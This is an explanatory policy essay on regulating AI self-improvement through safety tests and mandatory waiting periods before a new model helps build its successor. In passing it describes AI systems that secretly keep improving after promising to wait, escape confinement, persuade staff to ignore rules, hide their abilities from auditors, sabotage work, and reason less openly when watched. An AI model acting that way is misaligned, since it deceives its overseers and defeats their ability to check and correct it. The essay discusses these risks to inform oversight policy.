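Even a good safety test fails if it is applied at the wrong stage. Most legal duties and the most detailed company procedures still apply at release, after a model may have spent months helping to build the next one. Testing earlier means deciding on less evidence, since a model's most dangerous abilities may not appear until late in training. Developers could reduce this problem by testing during training each time the model's capability rises by a small, fixed amount. Faster self-improvement would then lead to more frequent tests.

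In most cases, the developer also chooses the tests, runs them and judges the results. Company policies often say what a developer may consider doing but leave unclear who makes the final decision. Zvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for complying with California's law that is separate from its own policy. OpenAI also has two documents, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Having two documents is therefore not a sign of bad faith, but regulators may be unable to enforce the stricter promises.

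Outside judges would help only if they knew what to look for. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models case by case will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. According to Common Dreams, they fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval. In the blind audit at Anthropic, one person found obvious sabotage in two hours, which suggests that their argument is too pessimistic about such cases. The objection is strong for models that hide their abilities, since auditors did badly against those. A regulator could require positive evidence of safety before approving a model, but at present that might mean refusing every advanced model.

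Competition weakens safety gates even when everybody can see the danger. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not rise. Several developers measure their risk against their competitors'. If each may lower its standard to match the others, all of them can end up with a standard that none would have chosen alone. OpenAI complains that it paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable rules, which is a good argument for a law covering all developers. But companies also influence the content of such laws. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI notes that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei says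 that passing his stronger proposals will now be one of his top priorities.

Finally, an American law requiring safety tests would not stop a Chinese developer or a foreign government's secret project, and people who download an open-weight model do not need permission to modify it. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and protect model weights and research secrets from theft. This would give American companies more time to be careful, though it would not verify anyone's goals. The large clusters needed to train leading models are easier to regulate than the models themselves, because they use hundreds of megawatts and are hard to hide. But if someone found a learning method as efficient as a human brain's, rules covering only the largest data centres would miss most of the people able to start a self-improving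 AI.

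## Imposing a waiting period before a new model builds the next

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. The rule applies without anyone first deciding whether the model is safe, which avoids some of the arguments over safety cases. Anthropic has promised to try a wait of 14 days, and its chief executive wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. On current estimates, waits of that length would delay the most capable systems by weeks or months. They would allow enough time for a practical check of each model, but not for strict verification.

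### Asking the AI to wait

In Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent", the programmers ask the AI to delay its takeoff while they catch up. Relying on a request fits the rest of his 2001 study, in which he said designers should assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. He also rejected any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard might work for a while but would eventually fail.

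The request works only if the AI already wants to cooperate. An AI with bad goals could refuse, or agree and keep improving itself in secret. The programmers would have to know its goals to trust its promise to wait, but they wanted the extra time to check those goals. Controlled ascent is more useful with an AI whose goals are nearly right. Such an AI would want people to find the remaining mistakes, so it would have a reason to wait.

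A company can impose a delay without the model's consent by not using the new model for research into its successor. This is practical in 2026 because a model can do research only when someone gives it chips, data and access to the company's code. The delay fails if the model can escape its confinement or persuade staff to ignore the rule. Delays imposed this way are therefore most reliable in the early generations of a self-improvement loop, and Yudkowsky's assumption becomes more realistic as the models improve.

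### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for a law. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei contrasts routine uses of AI, such as writing code that filters data, with strong recursion, in which each model builds the next without people. He thinks strong recursion may soon be possible and that any company would be unwise to allow it.

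His proposed law would set a limit between these extremes based on the model's age. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could later make the wait much longer. Regulators would not have to decide how much automation is too much, since a company could automate all its research as long as the AI doing it was old enough.

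Anthropic's own trial is much shorter. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei calls the trial an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He says even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure from investors and rivals. This is plausible, since Anthropic had listed its shares on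 19 November.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times, the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

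The waiting period will probably do little to slow self-improvement. Lifland reports modelling in which the wait delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, and the delayed training run can use whatever they discover. The main benefit is better security, especially if it prevents someone from stealing the weights.

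### Designing the rule

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) sets out the choices that a legal waiting period would involve. During training, a developer saves many copies of the model's current weights, called checkpoints. Wang prefers a rule under which nobody may use a checkpoint inside the company, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor.

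A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights produces a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. The auditor can later confirm which weights the company is running without holding a copy that could be stolen. The filing also provides a date that the company can't secretly change.

The waiting period could begin with the first checkpoint, the final one, or one similar enough to the model the company ends up using. Starting early lets testing overlap with training, but people then have to argue about what counts as similar. Filing a hash of the exact weights avoids that argument. However, a developer who fixes a flaw on day 20 then has new weights and, if the rule is read strictly, must start the wait again.

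Wang's rule would block all internal use of a new model except safety testing, while Amodei's would block only work that makes future models more capable. Wang's broader ban is easier to check because an auditor doesn't have to work out the purpose of each job. But it restricts the company more, since its lawyers and accountants can't use the new model either. Wang would let developers continue training the checkpoint and start training the next model. If the wait blocked training too, she argues, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. Algorithmic improvements would also accumulate during the wait, so the next model could be a larger jump in capability.

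A waiting period that delayed only public release would not interrupt the loop in which each model builds the next, and neither would a safety test at release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a release unless developers also delay development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that merely storing a powerful model's weights can expose a company to their theft.

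**Choosing the models.** In Wang's scheme, a family of models falls under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The scheme exempts harmless models by setting a minimum level of capability, and it penalizes developers that wrongly claim an exemption. Comparing with the last model that waited stops developers from avoiding the rule by improving their models in small steps. Suppose "substantially" means three points on Epoch AI's index, and after one model completes its wait, its developer trains a series of models, each two points better than the one before. If the rule compared each model with its immediate predecessor, none of the new models would have to wait. Under Wang's rule, the second new model would have to wait because it is four points ahead of the last model that did.

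A developer might finish a model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage. In such an emergency, Wang would let the auditor authorise early use of a single named checkpoint for that incident only. The body that sets the rules would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed time.

She would start with a wait of 10 days and perhaps raise it to 90, because more capable models can have problems that take longer to appear. These can arise, for example, when many agents work together, when tasks are very long, or when a model remembers earlier work. Auditors can't find out in two weeks how a model behaves after a month of accumulated memories.

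The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stronger rule, which Wang also quotes, that would allow only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to do AI research or help with it.

| Rule | Length of wait | What the company may not do with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Research aimed at making future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Improve the capabilities of future frontier models |
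| Wang | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | Anything except safety testing |
| AI Futures Project | Nine months | Any AI research |

The longer the wait, the further a developer's newest model would be ahead of the newest one allowed to do research. At twice the normal pace, a developer gains about 30 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap would then be about one point with a 14-day wait, five to seven points with a wait of 60 to 90 days, and 22 points with a nine-month wait. The last figure is larger than the 17-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. In practice these gaps would be smaller, because using older models for research would slow the developer down.

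### How much delay a wait causes

A 60-day wait delays each generation by less than 60 days, because the company continues its research with the previous model during the wait. Suppose each new model would take 120 days of research, including training, with the first model's help, and each generation doubles the speed of research. These numbers are invented. The first model has already completed its wait. The table shows the day each later model is finished.

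| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Third | 180 | 187 | 210 | 225 | 240 |
| Fourth | 210 | 224 | 270 | 285 | 360 |
| Fifth | 225 | 246 | 300 | 330 | 435 |

With a 60-day wait, the company finishes the second model on day 120 but can't use it until day 180. During the wait, the first model does half the research for the third. The second model then does the other half in 30 days, so the third arrives on day 210, only 30 days later than it would have without the wait. Three 60-day waits delay the fifth model by a total of 75 days, compared with 21 days for three 14-day waits.

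Longer waits add less delay per day of waiting. In the example, a 14-day wait delays the fifth model by 1.5 days per day of waiting, and a 90-day wait delays it by a little less than 1.2. The rate falls because an older model can sometimes finish the next one before the wait ends, and the rest of the wait then adds no delay to that step.

The wait also limits acceleration. Without it, the gap between models shrinks from 120 days to 15. With a 60-day wait it shrinks to 30, and with a nine-month wait only to 75. In the growth equation, some loops reach infinite efficiency within a year. This can't happen if every improvement has to wait before it speeds up research, because the speed of research on any day then depends on a model that existed some time earlier. However, a rule based on a model's age wouldn't delay a company from finding cheaper ways to run its older models and putting more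 copies of them to work.

More detailed models give delays of a similar size. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 126 days, and a 14-day wait by about 37, if research continued on the previous model during each wait. The total delay is therefore a little over two waits in the first case and less than three in the second, however many generations it takes to reach superintelligence.

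Lifland reports separate figures for two earlier milestones. He assumes the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |

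These are medians of very wide distributions. The later milestone moves further because AI has to go through more waits to reach it. The figures depend on how much AI speeds up research, which METR and its critics found so hard to measure at Anthropic. The more useful the newest model is compared with the previous one, the more developers lose by waiting and the more the wait slows the loop.

### Whether the wait is long enough

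Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is absurdly short. He assumes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI, and that each wait halts all progress towards the next model. Six waits would then delay that point by 84 days. He considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic, and the second certainly is. In the example above, the waits cause only half that much delay because research continues during them.

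Häggström's stronger objection is that three extra months would be welcome if nothing else were possible, but Anthropic could also stop building such systems. He also objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait but is willing to adopt it only if competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay this.

The usual reply is that a company that waits alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains. This is a reason to require the wait by law, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could wait at most 14 days. Lifland estimates that even a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would put a developer only about two months behind by the time AI can do all of the developer's research.

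Lifland welcomes the waiting period and wants it to be longer. He says even 14 days would be worthwhile as practice, but a few months would still be short compared with the many years he thinks it would take to make the risk very low. The AI Futures Project would prefer to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. It also thinks limiting the computing power companies use for research is more promising than approving models case by case.

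### Checking that a company has waited

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article by a software developer, objects that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has kept its promises. They never saw the original November date for pretraining and won't see the run begin. Anthropic decides when its security work is good enough. Tech Trenches finds nothing in Amodei's essay saying that anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model, or publish that record.

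The postponement has some independent support. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone the run, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. No comparable document supports the 14-day wait. In June, Anthropic argued for a "verifiable" way to slow or pause development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, but its own trial doesn't yet meet that standard.

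The trial could be much easier to verify if Anthropic filed hashes with an auditor, as Wang suggests, and gave its embedded evaluators the logs of every job that runs on the new weights. The logs are needed because a hash identifies a model but doesn't show what the company used it for. The evaluators would also need to know about every cluster, because the company could otherwise run the model on an undeclared one.

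The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Suppose a new model spends the first 14 days finding a way to make training runs more stable, so that models are less likely to learn to cheat. That is safety research, but more stable training also makes it easier to build a larger model. Similarly, a tool that finds security flaws in the company's code may also find inefficiencies. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether such work counts as safety work, although Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it.

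The exemption makes sense because a new model that may work on safety but not on capability could speed up verification without shortening the time to danger. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that current models can be useful for this. But the new model's own goals would still be unverified, and it might be helping to check itself. Wang's rule avoids most of this problem by allowing people to test the new model but not to use it as a researcher, although safety researchers then have to use an older assistant during the wait.

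### Rivals in China and at home

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind American developers. If they kept up their present pace, an American delay of 3.5 to 5 months would erase at least half of the American lead, and a nine-month rule might erase all of it.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could keep up their pace. They save effort by following American developers closely. They train models on the answers of better models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and may benefit from stolen secrets. The newsletter estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American models improve more slowly, there is less to copy. It concludes that limiting computing power or the use of AI in AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably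 not eliminate it.

That conclusion is less certain for a waiting period than for a delay in release. The wait restricts how a developer uses its own model but doesn't stop the developer from selling it. If a company released a model during the wait, a Chinese developer could use it for AI research before its maker could. This may be rare, because release usually comes later than internal use, but a law could prevent it by applying the same wait to both.

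Political opposition to a waiting period may remain however large the US lead over China is. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of China's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that anxiety about the lead is largely psychological and that people sustain it with misleading evidence of Chinese strength in other areas. Zvi thinks the lead is large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions. Lifland agrees that it leaves room for some delay, but not for the many years he wants, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

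Domestic critics suspect that strict rules would protect the companies proposing them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation in June, when Amodei first called for mandatory testing. Tech Trenches makes it against the November proposals, arguing that a company that has just sold shares in an $81 billion offering can afford government tests, evaluators and long waits much more easily than a newcomer.

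This is a better argument against the tests and evaluators than against the wait. Companies of every size have to pay for testing, but the wait mainly delays them, and the delay hurts a company most when its newest model is far better than its last. Who has to wait depends largely on which models the law compares. If a model has to wait only when it is substantially better than every model, from any developer, that has completed a wait, the rule would slow the leader and let others catch up. If the law compares each model with its developer's previous one, every developer near the frontier has to wait.

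Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose that any intervention should avoid disadvantaging cautious developers or creating rules that people could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. A voluntary waiting period puts cautious developers at a disadvantage because only they accept it. A legally required wait reduces this problem, but if an agency can lengthen it for some companies and exempt others, people could misuse the rule to concentrate power. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks.

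### What 14, 60 or 90 days could reveal

A 14-day wait contains only ten working days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it got access four weeks before release and worked on the evaluation for three. So 14 days is too short for a normal outside evaluation unless evaluators start with earlier checkpoints. But it is long enough for a developer to run its automated audits and have someone read the worst conversations, which is how Bowman identified the overt saboteurs.

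Sixty days give evaluators about 43 working days, enough for a full outside evaluation and some time to investigate the results. METR's planned eight-week investigation of the Claude break-ins would also just fit. A developer could use some of the time to repair the model. In 2025, Anthropic described a cycle in which it would look for signs of bad goals, find the approximate cause, rewind the last stage of training as far as necessary and try again. The company would start using a model for its own research only when the model appeared well aligned. Under Wang's rule, each repaired version would need a new wait, so two rounds of repair could extend the delay from 60 days to several months.

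Ninety days would be enough time for an investigation the length of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. Evaluators could also watch the model work on weeks-long projects, test groups of agents, and repeat an experiment when the first result was unclear. But they could still miss a problem in that time, since one of the Claude break-ins went unnoticed for seven months.

A longer wait helps little when the methods for testing a model are weak. Auditors spent 160 person-hours, with little success, on models trained to conceal their abilities, and two people could do that much work in a 14-day wait. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. Evaluators of such a model may be just as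 uncertain on day 90 as on day 14, and would need better ways to inspect its internals.

A waiting period on its own also doesn't require anyone to act on what auditors find. If they find bad goals on day 59, the developer may still use the model when the wait ends. Amodei's wider proposals would let the government block the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, so auditors could at least take their findings to the government.
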